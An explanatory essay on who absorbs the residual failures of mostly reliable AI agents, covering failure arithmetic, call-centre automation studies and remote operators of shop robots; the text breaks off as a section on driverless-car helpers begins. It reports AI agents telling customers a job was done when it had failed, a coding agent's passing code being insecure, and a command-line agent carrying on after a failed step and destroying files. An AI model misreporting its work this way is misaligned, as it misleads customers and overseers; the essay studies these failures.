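# Who Absorbs the Residual Failures of Mostly Reliable AI Agents

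## What residual failures are and what they cost

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by taking actions, such as running commands, answering a customer or driving a car. Organisations now give agents much of their routine work, and the agents still get some of it wrong. For example, robots made by the startup Telexistence stock refrigerated shelves with drinks in the back rooms of more than 300 convenience stores in Tokyo. When a robot occasionally drops a can, someone puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to help recover it, according to Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines*, which draws on a report by the news site Rest of World. The people who monitor the robots day and night are in Manila and work for a separate company, Astro Robotics.

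The dropped can is a residual failure, one that remains after an agent has become reliable enough for regular use. It is also an exception, a case that the agent cannot finish and a person must complete or repair. Telexistence is the vendor, the company that makes the agent. The store chain is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work (one company can be both). The worker in Manila is the overseer, the person who must watch the agent, approve its actions or take over from it. The hand-over from robot to worker is an escalation.

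A silent failure is one that neither the agent nor its monitoring flags, so people discover it later or never. For example, a customer-service agent fails silently when it promises a refund but the database has no record of one.

### Why a better agent can leave more failures

The people who clean up after an agent have to deal with the total number of failures, which can rise even as the success rate improves. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks a month and succeeds at 80% of them, leaving 200 failures. The vendor improves the success rate to 98%, and the deployer, encouraged, gives the agent 20,000 tasks a month. Now it leaves 400 failures, because the failure rate fell by a factor of ten while the volume rose by a factor of twenty. The total rises whenever volume grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls.

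FamilyMart, one of the Japanese chains, is about to try something similar. South China Morning Post's *Robot shelf-stackers replace human workers at FamilyMart stores in Japan* described a first rollout to 300 of the chain's 16,000 stores. Master Blaster (2026), in *FamilyMart's "physical AI" robot workers getting chilly reception in Japan*, reports that the chain will start installing the robots in every store from 2027. That is about 53 times as many stores, so Telexistence would have to cut failures per store by the same factor to keep the total remote workload from growing.

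This arithmetic has limits. Doing 20,000 tasks by hand would normally take far more labour than repairing 400 of them, so an organisation can save work overall while its exception handlers get busier. And a deployer whose volume stays fixed has fewer failures.

Longer tasks are more likely to fail. If a task has 50 steps and each step independently works 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time (0.99^50). At 69 steps, the chance of success drops below half. To finish the 50-step task 99% of the time, an agent could get only about one step in 5,000 wrong.

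The independence assumption ignores that agents can recover from errors and that one error can lead to others. A run may contain an error and still succeed because a later step offsets it, which is why *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) treats recovery as something to measure separately. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that success falls faster with task length than the independent model predicts, and attributes this to positive correlation between errors at different steps.

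That explanation seems incomplete, because correlation by itself only concentrates the errors in fewer runs. Suppose 1% of runs go wrong at every step and the other 99% at none. The errors are perfectly correlated and the average step is still 99% reliable, but 99% of tasks succeed. Correlation does harm when an agent could have recovered from one mistake but not from several in a row, or when the error rate rises as the task gets longer.

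Other evidence points the opposite way. In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that agents face a constant risk of failure per unit of task length, measured as the time a person would need. Ord abandoned that view in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton refitted the data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. Under this distribution, the chance of completing a task of length t is exp(−(λt)^k), and the risk is constant when k equals 1. Hamilton's estimates of k cluster around 0.6, which means the risk declines as the task goes on.

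Compared with constant risk, this implies higher success rates on long tasks and lower ones on short tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks would reach 99% success on tasks of about nine minutes under constant risk, but only on tasks of about half a minute with k at 0.6. A third curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and predicts a 99% length about twenty times longer. Ord considers the 99% length deeply uncertain.

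No one can settle this by measurement yet either. The data come from METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives figures only for 50% and 80% success, not for the higher rates that matter most for residual failures. METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% success would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored.

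### Four costs and their bearers

The most visible burden is repairing the damage in each case, and the work this takes depends heavily on what safeguards someone built beforehand. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly recounts how a user asked Google's Gemini command-line agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, the agent carried on as if it had worked, and each move then destroyed a file that the agent could not recover. Backups, logs and stored versions make such damage reversible, but some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email that someone has already read.

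The time needed to check for failures depends on the number of tasks, not the number of failures, because a reviewer has to look at the successes too. At two minutes a check, reviewing everything takes 33 hours for 1,000 tasks and 667 hours for 20,000. The reviewer finds one failure in every five tasks at 80% success and one in every fifty at 98%, and people tend to check less carefully when a system is usually right.

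Automated monitoring has the same problem. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successes. With the 80% agent and 1,000 tasks, the monitor raises 220 alarms, of which 180 are real. With the 98% agent and 20,000 tasks, it raises 1,340 alarms, of which only 360 are real. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, encountered this problem with actual monitors and advise using them to rank runs for human review, not to replace that review. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that monitoring can also add costs comparable to those of deploying the agents.

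Failures that nobody catches harm whoever relied on the result. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs of coding agents and confirmed 170 in which the code passed its tests but was insecure. Whoever later maintains or uses such code inherits the flaw. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that when an agent acts on the world directly, harm can occur before anyone can intervene.

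Finally, someone has to explain the failure, take the blame and pay compensation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) recounts the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about a refund. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay.

| Cost | What it includes | Who can bear it |
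|---|---|---|
| Repairing the case | Finishing the task, undoing damage | The deployer's staff; contract workers; customers who have to ask again; colleagues downstream |
| Watching for failures | Monitoring, approving, reviewing | The deployer's staff; contract workers; the vendor, if it runs the monitoring; customers who check for themselves |
| Harm from uncaught failures | Lost money, time or data; injury | Customers; colleagues downstream; bystanders; the deployer |
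| Answering for failures | Explanations, blame, fines, compensation | The deployer's staff; contract workers; the deployer; the vendor; insurers |

Residual failures may fall on people who were not meant to handle them. NVIDIA, which supplies hardware for the Telexistence robots, wrote that remote operators spare shop staff from dropping their work when a drink topples over. But an anonymous commenter quoted by Master Blaster, who claimed to have worked beside the robot, said that it malfunctioned often and that each time the commenter had to use an iPad or call someone. One unverified comment can't establish how common this is. Still, a vendor's count of remote interventions could easily miss problems that shop workers fix in the middle of other duties.

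### What a success rate leaves out

Most agent benchmarks report the average share of tasks completed on a single try. That average predicts the four costs poorly, because the costs depend on how failures cluster, how serious they are and whether anyone notices them.

Researchers have to run the same task repeatedly to see whether failures cluster. For *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), Li, Ko and colleagues at Microsoft and four universities built 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. They had each of 18 models attempt every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5, the best of them, succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times.

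The drop is bad for a deployer who needs every task done, but it would have been much larger if every task had been equally likely to fail. With a 66.5% chance of success on each task, only about 3 tasks in 10,000 would have succeeded 20 times in a row. Instead, the failures occurred in roughly half of the tasks, and a deployer who found out which ones could send them to people from the start. Qwen3.8-27B, which averaged 51.7%, succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks but every time on only 11%. Its failures are spread so widely that a deployer can sort out few tasks in advance, and somebody has to check nearly everything.

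Agents can also fail when they rerun a task they passed before. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents passed 24 tasks at least once in five repeats, but passed only 12 of those every time.

Rabanser and colleagues make the broadest attempt to measure all this, borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields. They define twelve measures in four groups: consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, which covers how often an agent breaks its constraints and how bad the results are. To measure how consistent outcomes are, they score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes it, and average the scores over all tasks. A task scores 1 when the agent always or never succeeds and 0 when it succeeds half the time.

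Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, accuracy rose a good deal, but overall reliability rose only a little. The models' stated confidence matched their average success more closely over time. But on one of the two benchmarks, it got no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, which a deployer would need in order to let an agent decide when to call a person. The evidence is fairly narrow. It comes from two benchmarks, one of which was cut to 26 tasks because the rest contained errors, and a language model graded the severity of violations.

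The same paper illustrates severity with two imaginary file-management agents that each succeed 80% of the time. One occasionally puts a document in the wrong folder, while the other permanently deletes documents from a shared drive. Brooker, in *It's time to be right*, also distinguishes the frequency of defects from their severity, and argues that an agent with rare but serious defects is useful mainly to experts, because debugging its output can take more understanding than producing it did. Brooker works on agent tools at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which has an interest in selling remedies for defects, but the argument doesn't depend on those products. A deployer may need a more skilled overseer for the rare failures than for the common ones.

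Perhaps the largest gap is in whether anyone notices the failure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs, of which 1,730 failed. In 616 of the failures, or 36%, the agent told the customer that the job was done. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but 3% for telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that independent checks prevent the problem, but only one setting had such a check, so Advani rightly treats this as a hypothesis. Across models, the share ranged from 13% to 79%. Other language models asked to judge whether the agent had succeeded did little better than chance at identifying the false claims.

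Evidence of an error is often available before it causes a failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using Claude, an AI model, to annotate them. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure occurred, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a personal-assistant system in real use, with 4,286 software tests and 827 further governance checks. An audit of 15 incidents found that the governance checks had prevented none of them, although they were good at stopping old failures from recurring.

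These percentages can't be compared directly because they measure different things. Advani counts false claims of completion, while *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* counts a failed run as silent if its last step looks correct, whatever the agent claimed. None of the figures gives the share of silent failures across all agents now in use.

A deployer facing these costs can reduce human oversight or improve escalation, so that people see the few cases that need them. Oversight is the cost that grows with volume, and each hour of it finds fewer failures as the agent improves. A manager can cut it immediately, and the temptation is greatest where customers or colleagues downstream will bear the harm. A deployer that must itself answer for the harm has more reason to pay for better escalation, provided the agent or a monitor can identify the cases that need a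 person. The question is whether, in practice, the costs of residual failures push deployers towards less oversight or better escalation.

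## Handling exceptions: call-centre work after automation

In a call centre, exceptions are customers the AI agent has failed to help, and staff often have to calm them down before helping them. Whether the AI agent makes this work better or worse depends a good deal on which cases still reach staff and what the company does with the time saved.

### Why the remaining calls are harder

Suppose a company receives 10,000 calls a month, of which 7,000 are easy and take staff 4 minutes each, and 3,000 are hard and take 12 minutes each. Staff spend 64,000 minutes on the phone, or 6.4 minutes per call. The company has an AI agent answer every call first, and the agent resolves 6,000 of the easy ones. Staff now take only 4,000 calls, 60% fewer than before, but 3,000 of those are hard. Their average call now lasts 10 minutes, so their total talking time falls by 37.5%, to 40,000 minutes.

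This is a selection effect. The AI agent has taken over most of the easy calls, while the remaining calls are no harder than before. Someone who spends six hours a day on the phone used to take about 56 calls, 17 of them hard, and now takes 36, of which 27 are hard.

The strain rises because the company needs fewer people, so each of them gets a larger share of the same 3,000 hard calls. If the company kept all its staff, each person would have as many hard calls as before and more time between them. If a manager cut staff in proportion to the drop in calls, 40 of every 100 people would remain to do work that needs 62 or 63.

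The agent can also make a case harder, for instance when a customer has to explain everything twice. If the agent's failed attempts added two minutes to each of the 4,000 remaining calls, the saving in talking time would fall from 37.5% to 25%.

Consultants to call centres describe something similar. One at Deloitte told the trade publication Customer Experience Dive that staff at some clients now get "edge case after edge case after edge case", and another said that workers may lose the lighter conversations that used to give them a break. Some companies are considering software that would give staff an easy call after a distressing one, but in the example above only one remaining call in four is easy, so few would be available. These accounts are impressions rather than measurements, and consultants sell advice on such problems.

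### The Alibaba experiment

Much better evidence comes from Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. In August 2024, Alibaba ran a randomised experiment with 647 Taobao customer-service workers, covering 680,676 text chats. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results. One of its five authors works at Alibaba.

For two weeks everyone worked as usual. For the next 17 days, 302 of the workers supervised an AI agent while the other 345 worked without one. The agent took only standardised requests, which made up 5.8% of all chats. More than half of its chats were about payments. The workers who supervised it still handled all their other chats themselves, and workers typically had about three chats open at a time.

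Software monitored the agent's chats and escalated them to a worker if the customer wanted something the agent couldn't do (a technical escalation) or sent messages that showed frustration or doubt (an emotional escalation). Workers could also take over a chat on their own initiative. In either case, the worker then had to finish the chat.

The workers were independent gig workers whom Alibaba paid per chat. For ordinary chats, the company multiplied this pay by a bonus based on quality. For standardised chats, it paid by volume, so a worker earned the same for a chat the agent finished alone as for one the worker had to rescue.

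About 65% of the supervised chats ended in an escalation to a worker, so this agent was not mostly reliable. Workers may have taken over some chats as a precaution, but the software alone escalated 53%. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people cope with frequent exceptions than of how they cope with rare failures.

Overall, standardised chats became 16.8% shorter in the group with the agent, and customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The effect on repeat contacts is less certain. Across the whole experiment, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within seven days. The agent appeared to raise this rate by 2.3 percentage points for standardised chats, but the rise could be chance. With the data grouped by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant.

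To compare the kinds of escalation, the researchers matched 11,069 supervised chats with similar chats that workers without the agent handled from start to finish.

| What happened in the chat | Share of supervised chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.928 points |
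| Worker took over unprompted | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | Down 3.2 percentage points (weak evidence) | Down 0.524 points |
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.858 points |

The paper's duration figures are slightly off because they are coefficients from a logarithmic model, taken directly as percentages. After exact conversion, technical escalations are 21% longer, emotional ones 50% longer, and chats that the agent finished alone 48% shorter.

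In technical escalations, workers repaired the agent's failures, though this took extra time. They mostly did not repair them in emotional escalations, and they also seem to have tried less hard. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over emotional escalations, compared with 10.0 for technical ones. A language model rated the workers as proactive in 44% of emotional transcripts and 58% of technical ones, but about equally empathetic in both.

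Wang and colleagues suggest that workers give up when a case looks hopeless. They also note that emotional escalations came later in the chat, when the customer was already annoyed, which matters for deciding when an AI agent should hand over. Pay may have contributed, since workers paid by volume have little reason to spend extra effort on an angry customer. But technical escalations were paid the same way, so pay alone can't explain the difference between the two.

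The table's estimate of the harm the agent did in emotional escalations is probably too high. The researchers identified these escalations by how the chats turned out but matched them to other chats by how they began, so the matched chats include many customers who never lost patience. Some of the customers who did lose patience with the agent would have lost it with a person too. Only the overall comparison between the two groups of workers is fully protected by randomisation.

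The longer durations include the customer's time with the AI agent, so customers clearly spent longer, but workers may not have. After taking over, workers exchanged about five rounds of messages with the customer, compared with about seven in the average chat in the experiment. The comparison is rough because the chats differ in kind, but it gives no sign that taking over a chat required more effort from a worker than handling a whole one.

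Ratings also fell for chats that the agent finished without escalating. These chats account for about two-thirds of the total fall when each fall is weighted by its share of chats. The customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, so the researchers suspect that they disliked how the agent communicated. A company that studied only its escalations would have missed most of the dissatisfaction.

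For workers who had the agent, the chats it did not handle became 1.8% shorter and their ratings rose by 0.09 points. These workers switched away from a customer less often and spent about six seconds less per chat attending to other people. The agent seems to have freed some of their attention, although the quality bonus also gave them a reason to direct it to these chats.

This gain may depend on Alibaba having kept the number of chats each worker had open at once the same during the experiment. A company that used the freed time to give each worker more chats, or to employ fewer people, might lose the benefit.

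The average duration across all chats fell by 3.2%, with no clear change in ratings or repeat contacts. Alibaba began giving the agent to all its workers the day after the experiment ended.

### More capable agents

Agents have improved greatly since 2024, so a newer deployment would be a better guide to what happens when exceptions are rare. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe five agents at their employer, the digital bank Nubank. The bank tested successive versions on real customers with questions about card delivery, debt, credit limits, card management and its products.

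The share of customers who got their problem solved without a person rose most in card delivery, by 29 percentage points from a low starting point. The first version could only look up information and transfer customers to staff, while later ones could track a delivery and order a replacement card. The share rose by between 2.9 and 7.5 points in three other areas and fell by 1.5 points for product questions, a drop the paper attributes to temporary technical faults.

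Nubank also asked customers, right after each conversation, how likely they were to recommend the service. The agent scored about 1 to 10 points below expert staff in four areas and 23.6 points below them in debt management, the hardest area.

The selection effect probably makes the AI agents look better than they are in this comparison. Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can raise its agent's satisfaction score by sending hard cases and frustrated customers to people. Those transfers would also tend to lower the staff's score. If both handled the same mix of customers, the gap would probably be wider.

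The paper doesn't report what share of conversations reach staff, or how much time and effort those conversations take. We therefore can't tell whether the people behind a much more reliable agent each face fewer bad conversations a day, or whether the bank has just assigned fewer people to handle them.

### What workers report

Surveys measure workers' strain more directly, but they are poor at isolating its cause. Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*, reports on a survey of 168 call-centre workers by the research institute of the Federation of Korean Trade Unions. Average customer complaints per day rose 18%, from 8.55 before AI was introduced to 10.08 afterwards. About 63% of respondents had received complaints about the AI systems, and 61% said working conditions had worsened. Only 24% had expected them to improve. The headline quotes a worker who now spends an extra hour after each shift on paperwork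 from calls.

The union institute has an interest in showing that AI harms workers. Its sample is small, and some of the percentages are hard to interpret because the sample includes people at call centres that had not introduced AI. The before-and-after comparison has no control group. The selection effect would produce more complaints per worker even if the AI annoyed nobody, although the complaints about the AI systems suggest that it did annoy people.

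A much larger American survey mostly covers different technology. In 2023 the Communications Workers of America, a union, worked with Cornell and McMaster universities to survey nearly 3,000 of its call-centre members. *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*, a statement to US senators by Salaam, the union's secretary-treasurer, reports that most respondents said tools giving automatic feedback on their calls increased their stress. The survey also linked greater use of AI tools to faster work, more surveillance and lower job satisfaction.

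Those tools score a worker's tone of voice or prompt the worker to follow a script. They do not handle customers alone, so the survey can't show how workers feel when they take over from an agent that does. "AI" is also too broad a category for this question, since the survey found that tools for training and for finding information about products and customers raised workers' job satisfaction.

### Does AI relieve the people who handle exceptions?

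Several companies and researchers have found that AI makes customer-service work easier or faster. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that advisers at the cosmetics company now need 64% less time to handle a case. To issue a discount code, they used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes, but now they type a request to an AI tool.

Alibaba tested such assistance on an even larger scale in early 2024, in a four-week randomised experiment reported in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The experiment covered 2.56 million chats and 5,940 customer-service workers, all with less than a year in the job. About half of the workers got an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. They could send, edit or ignore the suggestion, and they used it in about a fifth of their chats.

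Access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1%, or about six seconds, and raised customer ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. It had no clear effect on whether customers came back with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues also summarise an earlier study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in which an assistant helped technical-support workers, especially the less skilled, solve more problems per hour.

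These results are evidence of relief for workers assisted by an AI tool, but they don't measure the effect of an agent that takes the easy customers and leaves staff with the rest. At Taobao, an older chatbot already dealt with customers first, and workers in both groups handled the customers who remained. The experiment could therefore show the benefit of the assistant but not the burden that the chatbot created.

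Not all workers get this relief. Among the fifth whom customers had rated highest beforehand, using the assistant lowered ratings and led to more repeat contacts. The researchers think it disrupted how these workers juggled several chats at once. This complicates any plan to give the hardest cases to the best workers and rely on an assistant to lighten their load.

AI assistants can create extra work for call-centre staff. For *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 workers at one Chinese power company's call centre. The workers liked having a live transcript, which saved them from memorising addresses and meter numbers. But they had to correct the forms the assistant filled in, and one said typing a short description from scratch could be quicker than editing the assistant's draft. Most ignored its labels for customers'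 emotions because it mistook loud voices for angry ones.

The agent experiment at Taobao is the only evidence here on whether automation eases the work of the people who handle its failures. Workers who took over failed chats did slightly better on their other chats, but the experiment measured their speed and customer ratings, not their stress or fatigue. A company could settle much of the question by randomly assigning staff to teams with and without an AI agent that handles customers first, and recording hard cases per shift, sick leave and resignations.

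### What customers absorb

Customers do some of the exception handling themselves, by repeating their story, waiting for a person or coming back another day. *Customer Service Operations* (2026), which draws on interviews with the support company BlackBeltHelp, explains how chatbot design can cause this. A chatbot's time costs the company almost nothing, so developers let it try a fixed number of times before it transfers the customer. The transfer is "cold", meaning the chatbot does not stay to introduce the problem to the next person. Nubank's design, by contrast, requires the agent to pass on the whole conversation.

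Customers can lose a lot of time compared with what staff save. In the earlier example of the company with 10,000 calls, if the agent makes three attempts of two minutes each before it gives up, the 4,000 people it fails spend a combined 400 hours a month with it before they reach anyone. Staff save exactly the same amount of talking time. The 6,000 people the agent helps may well be better off, since they skip the queue, but the lost time falls on customers with hard problems.

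The Korean union institute also surveyed 706 people who had used AI systems at call centres. According to Lee, 18% were satisfied and 54% dissatisfied. Some 44% complained that consultations took longer, and 41% said the AI had not helped to solve their problem, compared with 35% who said it had. The survey doesn't compare these customers with people who spoke only to staff, and customers can be dissatisfied with staff too. At Taobao, customers gave one or two stars out of five to 35% of the chats they rated in the month before Alibaba introduced its assistant.

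If a company counts every conversation that ends without an escalation as resolved, its successes will include customers who closed the chat in frustration and customers who believed a false assurance like those in Advani's simulations. Counting repeat contacts would catch some of these cases, but not the people who never return.

### Companies that reversed their cuts

Companies may get more calls when customers cannot solve their problems with an AI agent. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because of a new AI voice bot. According to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, the bank claimed that the bot had reduced the number of calls, but union members said calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phone. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace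 tribunal.

In August the bank reversed the decision and apologised. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. The 45 people could keep their jobs, move to another role in the bank or take the redundancy payment.

According to the union, management admitted that it had not properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months. That was a forecasting error, and nothing published shows that the bot caused the extra calls. Still, colleagues covered the shortfall with overtime while the bank worked out its mistake. The reversal was small relative to the bank's contact-centre staff of about 2,400.

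The National Eating Disorders Association in the United States replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot four days after they won union recognition, as Salaam recounts, and shut the chatbot down soon afterwards when people posted its inappropriate answers on social media. Information Age also mentions that IBM rehired staff after automating much of its human resources division, though that case did not involve customer support.

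The Swedish payments company Klarna is the best-known case, though it is often misleadingly described as having replaced its staff with AI and then hired them back. Fortune (2024) reported in February Klarna's claim that its chatbot was handling two-thirds of customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff. The following year its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had put too much weight on cost, resulting in "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

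Klarna described its new trial of human support as "not a step back from automation", in a statement quoted by Mousico in *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul*. The trial's eventual aim was to replace the few thousand outsourced workers who answered Klarna's customers. By early 2026, Klarna said the chatbot was doing the work of more than 850 full-time staff, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*.

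Klarna's headcount shows no general return to hiring either. The company reported in February 2026 that its headcount had fallen by 49% since the end of 2022 while its revenue had grown by 104%, and it credited AI. The headcount figure covers the whole company and would not normally include contractors' staff, so it doesn't show how many people now answer customers.

Klarna is changing who some of those people are. Siemiatkowski said in early 2026 that the company was recruiting its most enthusiastic customers to work part-time from home, "just like driving an Uber" (Mitchell, 2026, *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*). This arrangement suits exceptions, which arrive irregularly and still need a person who knows the product. If Klarna pays these workers only for the hours it needs them, as the comparison with Uber suggests, they also absorb the cost of quiet periods.

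## Remote helpers for robots and driverless cars

Klarna uses part-time workers to cover exceptions that arrive at irregular times. Companies that run robots and driverless cars usually pool their remote helpers, so that one group serves a whole fleet. Each machine needs help so rarely that a helper assigned to it alone would spend most of the shift waiting.

Sharing remote helpers among many machines makes residual failures cheap to repair, as long as the machines fail at different times. When many need help at once, requests pile up, and some of the burden falls on people who neither work for the company nor use its service.

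### How pooling works

In a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 driverless cars, each car requests help once an hour on average, and each request takes a helper one minute. The fleet therefore makes 50 requests a minute, which keeps 50 helpers busy on average.

The company needs more than 50 helpers because requests arrive unevenly, but it doesn't need many more. If the cars send requests independently, the number in progress usually stays within about 14 of the average (two standard deviations of √50 each). With 70 helpers on duty, about one request in 200 has to wait, according to the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing.

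A small fleet needs far more helpers per car than a large one. Sixty cars would send one request a minute and keep one helper busy on average, but the company would need five helpers to make waiting about as rare as in a large fleet. Fifty separate fleets of 60 cars would therefore need 250 helpers, while a single pool serving the same 3,000 cars would need 70.

The same efficiency leaves the large pool with little slack. If requests double to 100 a minute, the 70 helpers can answer only 70, and the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After half an hour, 900 cars are waiting, and a new request takes about 13 minutes to reach a helper. Once requests fall back to 50 a minute, the helpers need another 45 minutes to clear the backlog. The 250 helpers in the small fleets could have answered all 100 requests a minute.

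If λ requests arrive each minute and each of c helpers takes s minutes to answer one, the backlog grows by λ − c/s requests a minute whenever that number is positive. Slower answers therefore increase the backlog just as extra requests do. If an unfamiliar problem takes a minute and a half, 70 helpers can answer only about 47 requests a minute, and they will fall behind even when requests arrive at the normal rate.

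### Shop robots and their helpers in Manila

The workers in Manila who look after Telexistence's shop robots form a pool of this kind, with about 60 people according to Human Progress. Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023) reports that their employer, Astro Robotics, had more than 30 people controlling robots in December 2023, when it was still in a pilot phase.

Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan’s robots as AI jobs move offshore*, another summary of the Rest of World report, states that the robots falter about 4% of the time. Each helper manages up to 50 robots and earns roughly $250 to $315 a month, about the same as a call-centre worker.

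Helpers in Japan would earn about five or six times the pay in Manila. A 2022 advertisement for robot pilots offered at least 1,450 yen an hour, according to SoraNews24's *Convenience store robot pilots wanted, wages start at 1,450 yen per hour* (2022). For 160 hours a month, that comes to 232,000 yen, or roughly $1,500 at 150 yen to the dollar.

Telexistence gave a better figure in 2022, before it installed robots in the first 300 stores. It said the robots could work without human assistance 98% of the time, according to the South China Morning Post. NVIDIA described the same figure differently, writing that the AI system successfully restocks drinks more than 98% of the time. The first wording suggests a share of working time and the second a share of drinks.

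The difference matters for staffing the pool. A busy store needs more than 1,000 drinks a day, according to NVIDIA's post. If the percentages are shares of drinks, such a store would have about 20 failures a day at 98% and about 40 at 96%. If they are shares of time, a robot that runs around the clock would need help for 29 minutes a day at 98% and 58 minutes at 96%.

The 4% figure can be roughly checked against another summary of the Rest of World report, Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs*, according to which helpers intervene about 50 times in an eight-hour shift, for up to five minutes each time. If each helper covers 50 robots, each robot gets help about once a shift, or three times a day. That is 0.3% of 1,000 drinks, or at most about 1% of the day, so the figure doesn't fit as a share of either drinks or time. If robots did need help 4% of the time, an average of two of the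 50 would need it at any given moment, which is more than one person could provide.

Fifty robots per helper is probably a maximum that few reach. If the 60 helpers each work 40 hours a week, about 14 are on duty at once, or one for every 21 of the 300 robots. If each helper intervenes fifty times per shift, each robot gets about seven interventions a day. Those take up to 2.5% of the day, which is closer to the reported 4%, especially if the robots don't run all the time. Seven interventions would still be only 0.7% of 1,000 drinks.

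So the 4% is more likely to be a share of time than a share of drinks, but the summaries leave this uncertain. The fall from 98% to 96% doesn't show that the robots got worse, because the two figures may not measure the same thing. Holistic News may also be unreliable on numbers. It puts the average Japanese minimum wage at nearly $2,400 a month, well above the starting pay in the advertisement for robot pilots.

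A helper who handles 50 interventions of up to five minutes each could spend as much as four hours of a shift steering a robot arm through a virtual-reality headset. Outsource Accelerator mentions cybersickness, a kind of motion sickness that headsets can cause. Rowel Atienza, a professor of machine learning at the University of the Philippines, told Rest of World that repeatedly putting on the goggles can be exhausting.

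The helpers' work may also reduce the need for them. Telexistence's *AIロボット「TX GHOST」を全国のファミリーマート店舗へ2027年1月から本格導入開始* (2026) says that the company uses data from every remote intervention to train its robots and expects them to need less help over time. In June 2025, Telexistence announced that it would pass such data to Physical Intelligence, an AI company in San Francisco, according to Holistic News.

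Telexistence has a reason to reduce these interventions. When Telexistence announced the first rollout, FamilyMart was to pay it a monthly fee covering the robot's labour, maintenance and remote support. Unless the fee rises with the number of interventions, each one costs Telexistence money, whereas a fault that shop staff fix themselves does not.

Telexistence will start installing a new robot, the TX GHOST, in FamilyMart stores in January 2027. It can restock up to about 1,800 drinks a day, but remote helpers will still stand fallen drinks upright. According to J-CAST ニュース's *ファミマで革新「作業時間を約7割削減」 飲料補充AIロボットいよいよ本格導入へ...全国の希望店舗で* (2026), the robots will go to stores that want them, so the expansion may be much smaller than the 53-fold increase implied by Master Blaster's report that every store would get one.

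FamilyMart expects a robot to save each store about 70% of the time staff spend managing the stock of drinks and restocking them, according to AdverTimes' *コンビニ“あるある”「レジに人がいない」問題の改善も狙う ファミマが明かした「飲料補充ロボット」で生まれる“時間の使い道* (2026). Staff still have to load the storage shelf the robot takes drinks from. The chain measured the saving in stores that already had the system, and wants staff to spend some of the saved time serving customers who would otherwise wait at the till.

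The anonymous commenter who claimed to have worked with the robot also found this loading a burden. According to Master Blaster, the commenter had to put a set number of items in specific places and considered the robot's floor rails a tripping hazard. The new storage shelf lets staff mix products, which may deal with the first complaint. Another commenter, who claimed to own two FamilyMart stores, thought installation cost 1.2 million yen and said most stores make less than 100,000 yen a month in net profit. If both numbers are right, a typical owner would spend at least a year's profit on the robot.

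### How much control car helpers have

Telexistence's helpers take direct control of the robot arm, where a mistake might break a bottle. A mistake with a car could kill someone, and most driverless-car companies don't let their helpers drive.

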